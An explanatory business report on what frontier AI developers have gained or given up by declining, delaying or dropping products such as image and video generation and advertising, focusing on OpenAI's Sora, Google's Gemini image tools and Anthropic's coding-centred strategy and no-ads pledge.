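# AI developers that decline profitable products: what it has cost them

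## What does it mean to decline a profitable product, and what could it cost?

In November 2026 OpenAI and Google both upgraded their image generators, the programs that turn a written description into a picture. Anthropic, their closest rival, had none to upgrade. People were making 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), and Google was moving its image editor to a newer model, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text*. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, draws charts and diagrams by writing code, but it does not make photos or illustrations, as customers can read on a help page, Anthropic's *Can Claude produce images?*

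Some leading AI companies have refused, postponed or withdrawn certain products while competitors made money from them. These products include image generation, video, voice cloning, erotica, advertising and AI companions, which are chatbots designed for continuing friendship, romance or role-play. People who worry about dangerous AI abilities sometimes ask developers to forgo one, and a common reply is that any company that did so would lose to a company that did not. Looking at what happened to developers that turned down products is one way to check that reply, at least for abilities that were never central to anyone's income.

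A frontier developer is a company whose best general-purpose AI models are among the most capable in the world at the time. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, makes the Gemini models. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes Claude and sells it mainly to businesses and programmers. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram and builds its own models. The AI division of Elon Musk's SpaceX makes the chatbot Grok. Anthropic's finances are the easiest to examine because in October 2026 it published an S-1, the registration statement a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public.

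### How a frontier developer earns money

Friar (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, describes the company's main sources of income in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. People and firms subscribe to ChatGPT. Software makers pay for how much their programs use OpenAI's models. Advertisers and sellers help pay for a free version.

A developer that sells metered access charges a price per million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. At the end of July 2026, a low-priced model called GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.20 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written, according to OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026). Fried (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that Anthropic has nearly 2,000 customers that each pay it $1 million or more a year. Many of its customers pay by usage and have no multi-year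 commitment, so they can leave quickly.

How customers pay affects whether a product makes money. A subscriber on a flat monthly fee who makes a thousand pictures costs the developer more than one who makes ten, but pays the same. A metered customer pays for every picture. An image or video tool can therefore be very popular and still lose money if most of its users are on flat fees or the free version.

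### The revenue-to-compute loop

Developers spend much of this income on compute, the computing power used to train models and run them for customers. This spending is supposed to pay for itself through a cycle called the revenue-to-compute loop. A developer rents or builds data centres, then uses the added compute to train a more capable model and serve more people. The better model attracts new customers, and existing customers use it for more of their work. Their payments, together with money from investors who have seen sales rise, pay for even more compute, and the cycle repeats.

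Friar backs this account with three years of OpenAI's figures. The company's compute, in gigawatts of electric power, rose from 0.2 in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Its run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion, or roughly $10 billion per gigawatt in each year. Friar believes that more compute would have brought in customers and money faster, but these figures can't show whether compute drove sales or sales drove compute. A company with growing sales also orders more compute, so both would rise together even if the extra compute did little for sales. As a finance chief who has to persuade investors to pay for data centres, Friar also has a reason to prefer the explanation that compute drives sales.

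A developer that stays out of a market gives up information as well as sales. *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) describes how better products bring more usage, and the developer learns from that usage what to improve. OpenAI also lists user feedback and a clearer view of future demand among the benefits of wider adoption.

The main fear about refusing income comes from the loop. A developer that turns money down can buy less compute, so its next model is weaker than it might have been. Customers move to a rival's better model, and the developer has even less to spend the following year. Eventually it also loses influence, because competitors see no reason to copy its standards and governments take advice from the companies whose models people use. This concern is most serious for a developer that exists, by its own account, to be a careful presence at the frontier.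 Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must legally balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The law thus leaves the company room to refuse a profitable product, but refusing might defeat that purpose if the lost income starts the loop of weaker models and declining influence.

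Long contracts give Anthropic more reason to worry about any lost sale. Its agreements for compute run for years and include minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity, as Fried notes, while much of its income comes from customers who could stop paying next month. An investor in Fried's article cites a total of $637 billion for these commitments, and Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a blogger's close reading of the filing, gives roughly $800 billion.

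Still, a developer's compute does not depend directly on the sales of one product, because investors supply so much of the money. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and raised $110.8 billion in financing, according to *AI*, a newsletter analysis of the S-1 (Parekh, 2026). At the end of June it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Declining a product harms such a company most if it makes investors doubt the rest of the business.

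A developer can also run short of compute, even when it has plenty of money. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* points out that a developer without spare capacity must limit usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer and perhaps more expensive compute elsewhere. Its products then share the same limited supply of chips, so declining one leaves more for the others.

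### Declining, delaying and dropping

A developer declines a product by never offering it, delays one by offering it later than it could have, and drops one by withdrawing it after launch or announcement. The three differ in what they cost the developer and in how well an outsider can measure that cost.

A developer that declines a product spends nothing on launching it but gives up all the income. It has no sales record, so anyone estimating its forgone revenue, the sales it would have made, has to start from what rivals earned and guess how far its own customers would have behaved like theirs. A developer that delays a product gives up only the sales it would have made in the meantime, plus any customers rivals have kept by the time it launches. A latecomer with a better product may win most customers back if they pay by usage and can switch at will, but it may not if they have signed long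 contracts or grown attached to a service that stores information about them. A developer that drops a product has already paid to build it and may anger the people who used it, but if the product reached the market, its sales and user figures make the loss easier to estimate.

None of the three words fits a company that could not have made the product. The best evidence that a company could have made it is a public demonstration, a working version inside the company or an earlier period on sale. The absence of a product from a company's range is weak evidence that the company chose to withhold it. Anthropic's help page on images, for instance, states what Claude does not do but gives no reason. Many cases lie somewhere in between, because a developer with skilled staff and plenty of money could acquire the ability within months if it chose to. Such a developer has declined to build the product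 as well as to sell it, so any estimate of what the decision cost should count the money saved on development.

A developer may decline a profitable product on principle, because it is short of compute, because its managers want to focus on something else, or because its lawyers expect lawsuits. The lost sales are the same in each case, but the motive affects what can be learned from the decision. A company that drops a video tool to free chips for a more profitable product has made a sensible business decision, which doesn't show how much it would sacrifice for a principle.

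### The penalty and its terms

The penalty for declining a profitable product is the developer's net loss of competitive position. It equals the gross profit the developer gives up, plus the users and investment it loses as a result, minus what the freed staff and compute earn elsewhere, the liabilities it avoids, and the business it wins through its reputation. A hypothetical developer that has a popular chatbot and decides not to sell a song generator can illustrate each of these.

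Gross profit is sales minus the direct cost of serving customers, which for an AI product is largely compute. Suppose the song generator would have sold $500 million a year and cost $300 million a year to run. The developer gives up $200 million a year, so using a rival's $500 million in sales to estimate the loss would give a figure 2.5 times the actual amount. This holds only if the developer can avoid the $300 million or put the chips to other use. If it has signed a contract with minimum payments and the chips stand idle, it loses the full $500 million.

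Some people want a single subscription that does everything. When some of them switch to a rival that offers songs, the company loses $60 million a year in profit from its chatbot. Investors who see a gap in the product range also pay a little less for new shares, which costs the existing owners the equivalent of $20 million a year. In real cases, this effect on investment is very hard to isolate because investors value the company as a whole and seldom say how a missing feature affected their offer.

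The engineers and chips that would have produced songs instead go to the developer's coding assistant, where they bring in $150 million a year after the cost of the chips. The size of this offset depends on how scarce compute is. It can exceed the forgone profit if customers are waiting to use the coding assistant, but it is close to nothing if the developer already has spare chips.

Record companies might have sued over songs that resembled theirs. A one-in-ten chance each year of a $400 million settlement amounts to an average loss of $40 million a year. But the average loss is a poor guide to the largest harms. Anthropic warned in its S-1 that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A developer that cannot insure a risk must bear any loss itself,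 so it may reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid that risk.

Finally, a broadcaster that distrusts the rivals' handling of copyright signs a contract worth $20 million a year in profit. A refusal can also drive customers away. Nolan notes Anthropic's warning that a dispute with the Pentagon, which followed one of its refusals, could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. When a refusal offends more buyers than it attracts, the effect on reputation adds to the penalty.

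For the song generator, the net cost is $70 million a year (200 + 60 + 20 − 150 − 40 − 20), about a seventh of the forgone revenue. If the same chips and engineers had earned $220 million on coding instead of $150 million, the net cost would have been zero.

Suppose instead that the song generator would have cost $600 million a year to run, against the same $500 million in sales. Refusing it saves the developer $100 million a year and costs nothing unless the songs would have drawn in people who paid for something else, or the product would have become profitable later. Later profitability is a serious possibility in this industry. For each dollar Anthropic took in during the first quarter of 2025, it spent roughly $2.51 on compute and infrastructure, by Parekh's account. By the second quarter of 2026 it spent 48 cents and reported an operating profit of $974 million. Someone judging by the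 earlier quarter alone might have concluded that the company's whole business was worth declining. The proper test is profit over a product's life, which even the developer can only guess at if the product never went on sale.

### Core and peripheral capabilities

The likely size of the penalty depends mainly on how central the capability is to the developer's business. A core capability brings in a large share of the developer's revenue or speeds up its own research. A peripheral capability is one that the developer's main products can sell without. The boundary can shift as buyers' expectations change. In *Code-driven AI illustrations are more useful than images from dedicated image models*, Willison (2026) recalls expecting, before text models learned to produce good designs by writing code, that many business customers would want an image generator as part of any contract. That demand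 would have moved image generation closer to the core.

Coding is central to Anthropic's revenue and to its own research and development. Parekh attributes the company's growth to Claude Code, its programming tool, and Claude Cowork, its companion product for office work. Claude also writes a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and does an increasing part of its research, according to the passages of the S-1 that Nolan quotes. OpenAI reported a similar benefit when its model GPT-5.6 Sol helped rewrite the software that runs its models for customers, which cut the cost of serving them by 20 percent. A developer that gave up coding would have less money for compute and would make slower progress with the compute it still had. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its AI comes to drive its own improvement.

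Freed staff and compute would also offset less of the loss. In the invented example, the song generator was cheap to refuse largely because a coding assistant could use the same chips at a good profit. A developer that refused the coding assistant would have to move its chips to the song generator.

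## What did image and video generation bring the developers that sold it?

Image generators brought OpenAI and Google tens of millions of new users in 2025. How much those users paid is harder to establish, because both companies bundle image generation into subscriptions with many other features. OpenAI's video app, Sora, was popular for about two months, cost far more to run than it earned, and closed within seven months of its launch.

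### Two image launches in 2025

OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT in the last week of March 2025, and pictures in the style of the Japanese animator Hayao Miyazaki became a craze. On the Monday after the launch, a million people signed up for ChatGPT within an hour. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recalled in Fortune (2025) that ChatGPT had taken five days to reach its first million users in 2022. More than 130 million people, including existing users, made over 700 million images in about a week, according to company figures in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's image generation explodes with 700M creations in first week*. *Building, launching, and scaling ChatGPT Images* (Orosz, 2025), which draws on interviews with OpenAI's engineers, puts new sign-ups in the first week at 100 million.

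None of these counts measures how many of the newcomers were still using ChatGPT a month later. There is some evidence that people paid. Around the launch, ChatGPT's mobile app had record revenue and more than 200 million weekly users for the first time, according to estimates by the app analytics firm Sensor Tower, reported in Mobile Marketing Reads' *ChatGPT hits 200 million weekly users following viral GPT-4o image generation launch*. Free users could make only a limited number of images, so those who wanted more had a reason to subscribe. But existing users who upgraded would also have raised revenue, so the record doesn't show how many newcomers became paying customers.

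The surge also used up compute. Altman warned at the time that shortages of capacity could delay other products, The Decoder notes.

Google had a similar success that August with an image-editing model nicknamed Nano Banana. People uploaded photos of themselves or their pets and had the model turn them into toy figurines. By 8 September the Gemini app had gained 23 million first-time users, 13 million of them in the previous four days, according to posts by Google vice president Josh Woodward that ForkLog reproduces. Gemini passed ChatGPT to become the top app in the United States, Canada, Britain and Germany. The Decoder's *Google Gemini overtakes ChatGPT for the first time* reports that Gemini had nearly 450 million monthly users in July. It later reached 650 million.

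Woodward's 23 million would account for only a little over a tenth of that rise, though the count stops in early September and the model probably attracted many more people afterwards. According to a summary of Business Insider's *Google Gemini exec says Nano Banana made its app a hit*, Woodward also said that many people who came for pictures went on to use Gemini for other tasks, and that the app's users became younger and less predominantly male. This is the most direct evidence that newcomers stayed, but it comes from an executive with an interest in the app's success and includes no retention figure.

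Gemini topped the app charts in several countries, but iPhone users had spent only $6.3 million in the app in 2025 by the middle of September. That figure comes from *Gemini overtakes ChatGPT on App Store*, which also attributes a 45 percent jump in downloads to the new model. The total excludes purchases on Android phones and subscriptions bought on the web, so Google's income from Gemini subscribers was higher.

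### How much of ChatGPT's use involves pictures

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard, gives a better idea of what people did once they had joined. The study sampled messages from adults who were logged in to consumer accounts. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of the paper, the sample contained 1.58 million messages drawn at random from more than 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and July 2025. Software sorted the messages by topic, by task, and by whether the user was asking for information, requesting a piece of work or expressing a feeling. The researchers did not read the messages, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*.

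Practical guidance, information-seeking and writing together made up nearly 80 percent of ChatGPT conversations. Multimedia, the category that includes image generation, rose from 2 percent of messages to just over 7 percent in a year, according to Campaign Asia's *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds*. Its share spiked in April 2025 after the image launch. Total messages grew more than fivefold over roughly the same period, so multimedia messages must have grown roughly twentyfold. Many people evidently kept making images after the April spike.

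Multimedia's share of ChatGPT messages has changed little since then. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts it at 7.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, after another new image model in April, and above 10 percent in Brazil and Colombia. OpenAI calls multimedia the fastest-growing use of ChatGPT. The category also includes analysing and finding media, so requests for new pictures make up less than 7.8 percent of messages.

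The share of messages a use accounts for is a poor guide to the share of income it brings in. Computer programming accounted for only about 4 percent of messages in the 2025 study, less than multimedia, yet AI developers now compete hardest for programmers and their employers. Much AI-assisted programming happens outside the consumer version of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) notes that the company's current usage data exclude business accounts and Codex, and therefore probably understate business and technical use.

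The share of messages could also understate what pictures are worth. Someone might join ChatGPT to turn a family photo into a cartoon, make three pictures, and then spend a year asking for help with homework. Nearly all of that person's messages would count as something else, even though image generation brought them in. Woodward described this pattern at Google. In the 2025 study, people who had joined ChatGPT at a given time tended to use it more as the months went by, which is some indirect support. But the sample ended about four months after the image launch, and the finding covers all users, not just those who joined to make images.

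### What a specialist seller earns

The revenue of Midjourney, a small company that sells image generation by subscription, gives a rough idea of what people will pay for pictures alone. The research firm Sacra estimated Midjourney's annual recurring revenue at $200 million in 2023. AI Magazine (2026) gives a figure of $500 million and reports that the company became profitable by August 2022 without outside funding.

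The higher figure is doubtful. Latka, a database of company finances, also lists $500 million, but with only 100,000 customers, each of whom would have to pay $5,000 a year. Midjourney's most expensive plan costs $1,440 a year. Sacra's numbers are also inconsistent. It estimates 1.4 million subscribers paying about $30 a month, which would produce roughly $500 million a year, two and a half times the revenue it reports. Midjourney's annual sales are probably between $200 million and $500 million, but these sources don't support a more exact estimate.

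Even $500 million would be 2.5 percent of the $20 billion run-rate that OpenAI reached in 2025. A frontier developer that entered the market late could not count on earning the full $500 million, because OpenAI and Google let people make some images for free.

Midjourney's pricing helps explain how such a small company could make a profit. The company offers no free version, and its plans cost from $10 to $120 a month, with more time on its chips for customers who pay more. OpenAI offered video generation on much more generous terms.

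### Sora's audience and its income

OpenAI first showed Sora, a model that turns written descriptions into video, in February 2024. On 30 September 2025 it released a more capable version with speech and sound effects, along with a new app (OpenAI, *Sora 2 is here*, 2025). Users could make short clips featuring themselves or their friends and rework other people's clips. ContentGrip's *OpenAI's Sora app hits a wall after early success* compares the app to TikTok.

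The app reached a million downloads in five days, even though only iPhone owners with an invitation could use it at first, according to Sherwood News. Ubergizmo (2026) cites estimates from the app-tracking firm Appfigures that monthly downloads peaked at about 3.3 million in November 2025 and had fallen to 1.1 million by February. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that daily users peaked at around a million shortly after launch and soon fell by more than half.

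Sora's clips spread well beyond its app, but other companies gained most from that. People mainly watched AI videos on Instagram and TikTok, which have billions of users and sell advertising, while Sora had about 5 million monthly users, according to Sacra's *Why Sora failed*. Interest outside the app faded too. Sherwood News found that only 20 YouTube videos with a Sora hashtag reached a million views in the first half of December.

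In-app purchases in Sora peaked at $540,000 in December and fell to $367,000 in January, according to ContentGrip. Dataconomy reported that by late January people had downloaded the app 9.6 million times and spent $1.4 million in it, or about 15 cents per download. Purchases over the app's lifetime totaled $2.1 million.

These figures understate Sora's income, because most of it came through ChatGPT subscriptions. The $20-a-month plan allowed a limited number of 15-second clips, and the $200-a-month plan allowed higher-resolution clips of up to 25 seconds. The number of people who subscribed because of Sora is unknown, and even OpenAI might struggle to work it out, since the same fee also paid for the chatbot.

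### Why video takes so much compute per sale

A ten-second clip at 24 frames a second contains 240 pictures that must be consistent with one another. A cup on a table in the first second should still be there in the ninth. Sora and similar models begin with random noise for the whole clip, divided into small blocks of space and time, and turn it into a video over many passes. In each pass, the model compares blocks across the clip to keep them consistent. If it compares every block with every other, doubling the length of the clip quadruples the number of comparisons. Developers compress the video first to reduce the number of blocks, but generating it still takes a great deal of calculation.

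Sacra estimates that video needs about 100 times as much compute as text. It puts the cost of a ten-second Sora clip at roughly $1.30, for 40 minutes of AI chip time, either on one chip or split among several. One good clip may take several attempts, each costing about the same.

OpenAI let free users make about five ten-second Sora clips a day. At $1.30 each, a free user who used the full allowance would have cost the company about $195 a month. A $20 subscription would have covered about 15 such clips, with nothing left for the subscriber's use of the chatbot. More users would have made Sora's finances worse unless OpenAI had raised prices, cut the allowance or found a much cheaper way to generate video.

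Estimates of Sora's running costs vary widely. Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) reports that Forbes put OpenAI's spending on users' videos at $15 million a day and that an OpenAI executive called the economics "completely unsustainable". *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives a loss of roughly $1 million a day. At Sacra's cost per clip, $15 million would pay for about 11.5 million clips a day, or more than 11 for every daily user at the app's peak. Subscribers and outside software makers also used the model, but $15 million a day still looks implausible for most of the app's life. A loss of $1 million a day fits the smaller audience of its later months.

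Even at the lower rate, OpenAI would have lost about $175 million on Sora between its launch and the closure announcement, more than 80 times what people spent in the app. If that loss excludes subscription income, OpenAI would have needed about 1.5 million people to pay $20 a month for Sora alone to break even.

### The closure of Sora and OpenAI's change of direction

OpenAI gave up selling video generation altogether. It announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora, and the service ended on 26 April. It also stopped offering the model to outside software makers. *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026) reports that the company dropped a plan to add video generation to ChatGPT as well.

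An OpenAI spokesperson attributed the Sora shutdown to focus and growing demand for compute, and said the Sora team would continue its research on simulating the physical world to help robots, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reports that the company also wanted a simpler range of products. Investors were more interested in a "super app" combining ChatGPT with coding assistants for businesses, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). OpenAI shelved its plan for erotica in ChatGPT that same week.

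OpenAI dropped video generation partly to catch up with Anthropic, which had never sold it. OpenAI cut side projects to concentrate on ChatGPT and compete with Anthropic for programmers and business customers, according to *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西.

Sora also had legal and ethical problems. Ubergizmo reports that users filled the app with fake videos of celebrities, politicians and historical figures despite OpenAI's restrictions, and Sora 2's launch had raised serious copyright concerns, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Kills Sora and Loses Disney's $1B Investment* (2026). Fear of lawsuits may have made the decision to close Sora easier. But the spokesperson attributed the closure to focus and compute, and Sora's finances were bad enough to justify it without any ethical objection. People in the industry told Field that Sora lagged behind competing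 video models, so it may also have been a weaker product than it first appeared.

The most visible loss was a deal with Disney. The three-year agreement would have let Sora's users make videos with characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars, and Disney would have invested $1 billion in OpenAI. The companies ended the partnership when Sora closed, before any money changed hands. Bloomberg notes that the deal consisted entirely of stock warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, so Disney was not going to collect a cash licensing fee.

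Disney's $1 billion would have been an investment for a stake in OpenAI, so it doesn't count as lost Sora sales. OpenAI also had little trouble replacing it. In the same week, it announced another $10 billion from investors, which took its latest funding round above $120 billion, according to Field. Disney's planned investment was less than 1 percent of that total.

Closing Sora did no visible damage to ChatGPT's popularity. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users when OpenAI announced the closure, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion by late September. Those totals could hide the departure of some video enthusiasts, including people on expensive plans. But OpenAI probably saved more on compute than it lost in revenue, because Sora's known sales were small.

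### Images and video in late 2026

OpenAI kept its image generator and has continued to improve it. People made 700 million images in the first week of the 2025 craze. In early September 2026 they were making more than 3 billion a week with OpenAI's tools, according to the company's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), and by early November they were making 4 billion. The November update also lets people make GIFs, the nearest thing to video that OpenAI now offers in ChatGPT.

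Google sells both image and video generation. Its current range includes the Nano Banana image models, the Veo video generator and a newer family that starts with video, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni*. On 5 November Google announced a model in that family that makes clips of up to 15 seconds and lets users revise them through conversation. *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that only subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan could use the model in the Gemini app at first, though free users could try some of its features in two other Google tools. Google can pay for an expensive video service out of its advertising income, but people outside the company don't know whether the service makes a profit.

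Sora may return under another owner. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported that in October 2026 OpenAI was discussing a deal with a startup that makes AI video for filmmakers. The startup's founders are the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg, the former Dropbox finance chief Sujay Jaswa and the former Sora team leader Bill Peebles. According to 智东西, the startup would adapt the model and sell it as a professional tool, and OpenAI would receive shares in the company. The two sides had not settled whether OpenAI would hand over the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone needs to run it independently.

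## How did Anthropic grow without selling images, video or advertising?

Anthropic grew by selling Claude to businesses, especially for programming, and charging most of them by the amount of text the model reads and writes. Its revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and none of it came from image or video generators or advertisements. But far fewer people use Claude than ChatGPT or Gemini, and about 12,000 customers supply nearly three quarters of Anthropic's revenue.

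### How Claude draws without an image model

According to Anthropic, Claude makes charts and diagrams by writing HTML, the language of web pages, or SVG, a text format that describes a picture as a list of shapes. If a shopkeeper wants a bar chart of four quarters' sales, Claude calculates the height of each bar and writes four rectangles and their labels into a file, which the shopkeeper's browser displays. If one figure is wrong, the shopkeeper can correct a single number without changing the rest of the chart.

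An image model, trained on huge numbers of captioned pictures, produces the picture directly. Many such models work as Sora did, refining random noise until it fits the user's description. They can produce a convincing photograph of a dog on a beach, which would take an impractical number of shapes to describe in SVG. They are less suited to a sales chart, because nothing in the process ties the height of a bar to a number, and correcting one label means regenerating at least part of the picture.

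Because Claude draws by writing code, Anthropic also doesn't have to train and run a second kind of model. Programmers already pay for Claude's coding skill, and improving it can also improve the charts Claude draws.

Several of Anthropic's office products rely on this method. Claude Design makes mock-ups of apps and websites, one-page documents and other layouts. Anthropic built it into ordinary conversations, along with tools for documents and slides, and people have since made more than 45 million items with the three tools, according to Anthropic's *Build live dashboards and animate explainers with Claude* (2026).

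That announcement, on 8 October 2026, also introduced Claude Motion, the nearest thing Anthropic has to a video tool. A business customer can ask for a 30-second explainer of a quarterly report, and Claude writes code that animates text, charts and shapes. The customer can download the result as an ordinary video file. The video contains no AI-generated footage or people.

Code is cheap to produce. Sacra's company profile *Anthropic* lists Claude Opus 5.5, a model for complex work, at $20 per million tokens written. At that price, an animation that took 10,000 tokens of code would cost about 20 cents, plus a little for reading the request. A Cantor Fitzgerald analyst estimated that a ten-second Sora clip cost OpenAI about $1.30, Forbes reported in late 2025.

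Customers who want photos or film can get them from other companies without leaving Claude. In a sample request in Anthropic's *Claude Design*, Claude plans a sales promotion and then generates the campaign material in Canva, another company's design program. Users of Claude Motion can open their animations in Runway, Luma AI and other video tools. Runway also offers a plug-in that lets Claude call outside image and video generators, including Google's Veo and Nano Banana models. The plug-in's page, Anthropic's *runway-api*, shows only 874 installs. That suggests few Claude users want generated video, although those who do may go directly to Runway or Google.

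Anthropic added more visual tools in November: shared whiteboards, spreadsheets and dashboards (*Claude Whiteboards, Claude Sheets, and Claude Data*, 2026). It still had no image or video model at the end of the month. Its *Release notes* for November cover meeting notes, personal finance and desktop apps, among other things, but no image or video generator. The new Claude models in its *Announcements* that month were for coding, finance and science.

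### Why Anthropic has no image or video model

Joel Lewenstein, Anthropic's design chief, told Fast Company in autumn 2025 that the company had ruled out image and video generation because of its mission. He may have meant that such tools do harm, or just that they don't advance that mission.

Scott White, the product lead for Claude, explained the choice mostly as a matter of priorities. In an early 2026 interview with Tom's Guide, *AI is giving people professional superpowers*, he called helping people with bigger and harder problems "the most critical path" for the company. By his account, Anthropic aims to create safe AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person) by solving hard problems, often ones people have at work. On that reasoning, an image generator would distract from the mission even if it never harmed anyone.

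The company's history supports this explanation. The Decoder reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's head of science, said the company had shifted its focus at the end of 2024 from chatbots to more complex tasks such as research and programming. The craze for OpenAI's image generator began in March 2025. Anthropic chose its direction before anyone knew how many users a good image generator could attract, though it has had plenty of time to reconsider since.

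Emarketer's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* lists AI browsers, shopping tools and image generators among the products Anthropic has declined to offer. These products raise quite different ethical questions, and few people think it is wrong in principle to make a web browser. A company that skips all of them is more likely to be concentrating on something else than to object to each one.

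A fear of lawsuits or a shortage of compute would explain Anthropic's reliance on partners for images and video at least as well as a moral objection would. Anthropic's customers still get the pictures, while other companies supply the chips and take most of the blame for any fakes. There are some signs of a moral objection to generated video. Anthropic advertises the absence of AI-generated people in Claude Motion as a feature, and users of Sora had filled that app with fake videos of real people. But a company that thought generated video was wrong would have little reason to send its customers to Runway for it.

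Anthropic was short of compute in 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on compute under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts. This spending was the main reason the second quarter's operating profit turned into a $567 million loss in the third. Anthropic lacked available chips rather than money, since it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit at the end of September, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

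An image or video generator would have competed for those chips. Sacra calculates that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times its spending on compute and infrastructure, including the cost of training new models. Sora earned a small fraction of what it cost to run. Moving chips from coding to a product like Sora would have been an expensive mistake, even for a company with no ethical doubts about it.

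Focus is the best-supported explanation for why Anthropic has no image or video model. The shortage of compute gave the company another reason to keep to that decision, but the figures on the shortage are from 2026 and can't explain a choice made in 2024. Principle may also have played some part, but Anthropic has never had to show how much money it would give up for principle, because its commercial interests favored the same choice.

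### The promise to keep Claude free of advertising

Anthropic gave much fuller reasons for refusing advertising. In February 2026, around the time OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT, Anthropic published *Claude is a space to think*. In it, the company promised that users would not see sponsored links beside their conversations, that advertisers would not influence Claude's answers, and that Claude would not mention products for pay unless the user had asked for such placements.

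The argument is mainly about incentives. In its example, a person tells an AI assistant that they are sleeping badly. An assistant with no advertisers would look into possible causes, such as stress, habits or a noisy bedroom. A developer paid by advertisers would also have a reason to make the assistant look for a chance to sell something, perhaps a mattress. The two aims will often agree, since some people do need a new mattress. When they don't, the user may be unable to tell whether the assistant recommended something because an advertiser paid for it. Search engines at least show sponsored results in a list with other results, where people have learned to look for them.

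Anthropic thinks keeping ads outside the answer would not remove the problem. A developer that sells space beside a conversation earns more when people talk for longer and come back more often, even though the most useful answer might be a short one that settles the matter. People also tell a chatbot things they would not type into a search box, and an appreciable share of conversations with Claude concern sensitive or deeply personal subjects.

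Another part of the argument is that developers train AI models towards goals but can't fully predict the resulting behaviour, so a developer that rewarded a model for advertising income might get forms of persuasion it never intended. This worry is reasonable for ads that affect how a model answers. It is much weaker for a banner that a separate program places on the screen, so long as the developer doesn't reward the model in training for income from the banner. Anthropic concedes that clearly marked ads or ads that users choose to see might avoid some of its concerns, but argues that advertising tends to spread once a company relies on the income.

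Charging users also gives Anthropic a bad incentive, because most of its revenue depends on how many tokens its models read and write. It earns more when Claude uses more tokens than an answer needs. But customers can see the bill and switch to a cheaper model, while someone who reads a recommendation slanted by advertising may never find out. Anthropic's argument against advertising is therefore strongest where users can't easily check the advice they get.

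OpenAI defends ads by saying they help pay for a free version of ChatGPT. Anthropic replies that it can widen access in other ways, including small models good enough for a free service, discounts for nonprofits and possibly cheaper subscriptions or lower prices in some countries. Unlike ads, none of these brings in money from people who never pay.

Anthropic also leaves itself room to change the promise, writing that it will be open about its reasons "should we need to revisit this approach." It wants Claude to handle purchases and bookings for users who ask, and it does not say in the promise whether it might take a commission on them. If some sellers paid higher commissions than others, Anthropic would face much the same temptation as with advertising, although it writes that it wants Claude's only incentive to be giving a helpful answer.

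Anthropic used its refusal to sell advertising as marketing, running a Super Bowl campaign that promised Claude would stay free of ads, according to Sacra. This doesn't make its argument insincere, but the promise was easier to make because Anthropic had few consumers to show ads to and many business customers who would dislike them.

### What advertising in ChatGPT has earned

OpenAI's advertising business reached a run-rate of $1 billion a year at the end of August, less than 200 days after launch, with tens of thousands of advertisers, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Friar said in early December that the run-rate was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, the online shopping day on 30 November. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) notes that the latest figure may reflect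 a seasonal peak.

A run-rate is much higher than a year's actual sales when a business is growing this fast. If ad sales rose steadily between the dates OpenAI has given, they will total roughly $900 million for 2026. OpenAI has projected about $35 billion in total revenue that year, so ads would supply less than 3 percent of it.

OpenAI's advertising run-rate of $2 billion to $3 billion is still only around $2 a year for each of its roughly 1.2 billion weekly users. The average is higher among users who see ads, because many others pay for an ad-free subscription or live in countries where OpenAI has not yet introduced ads.

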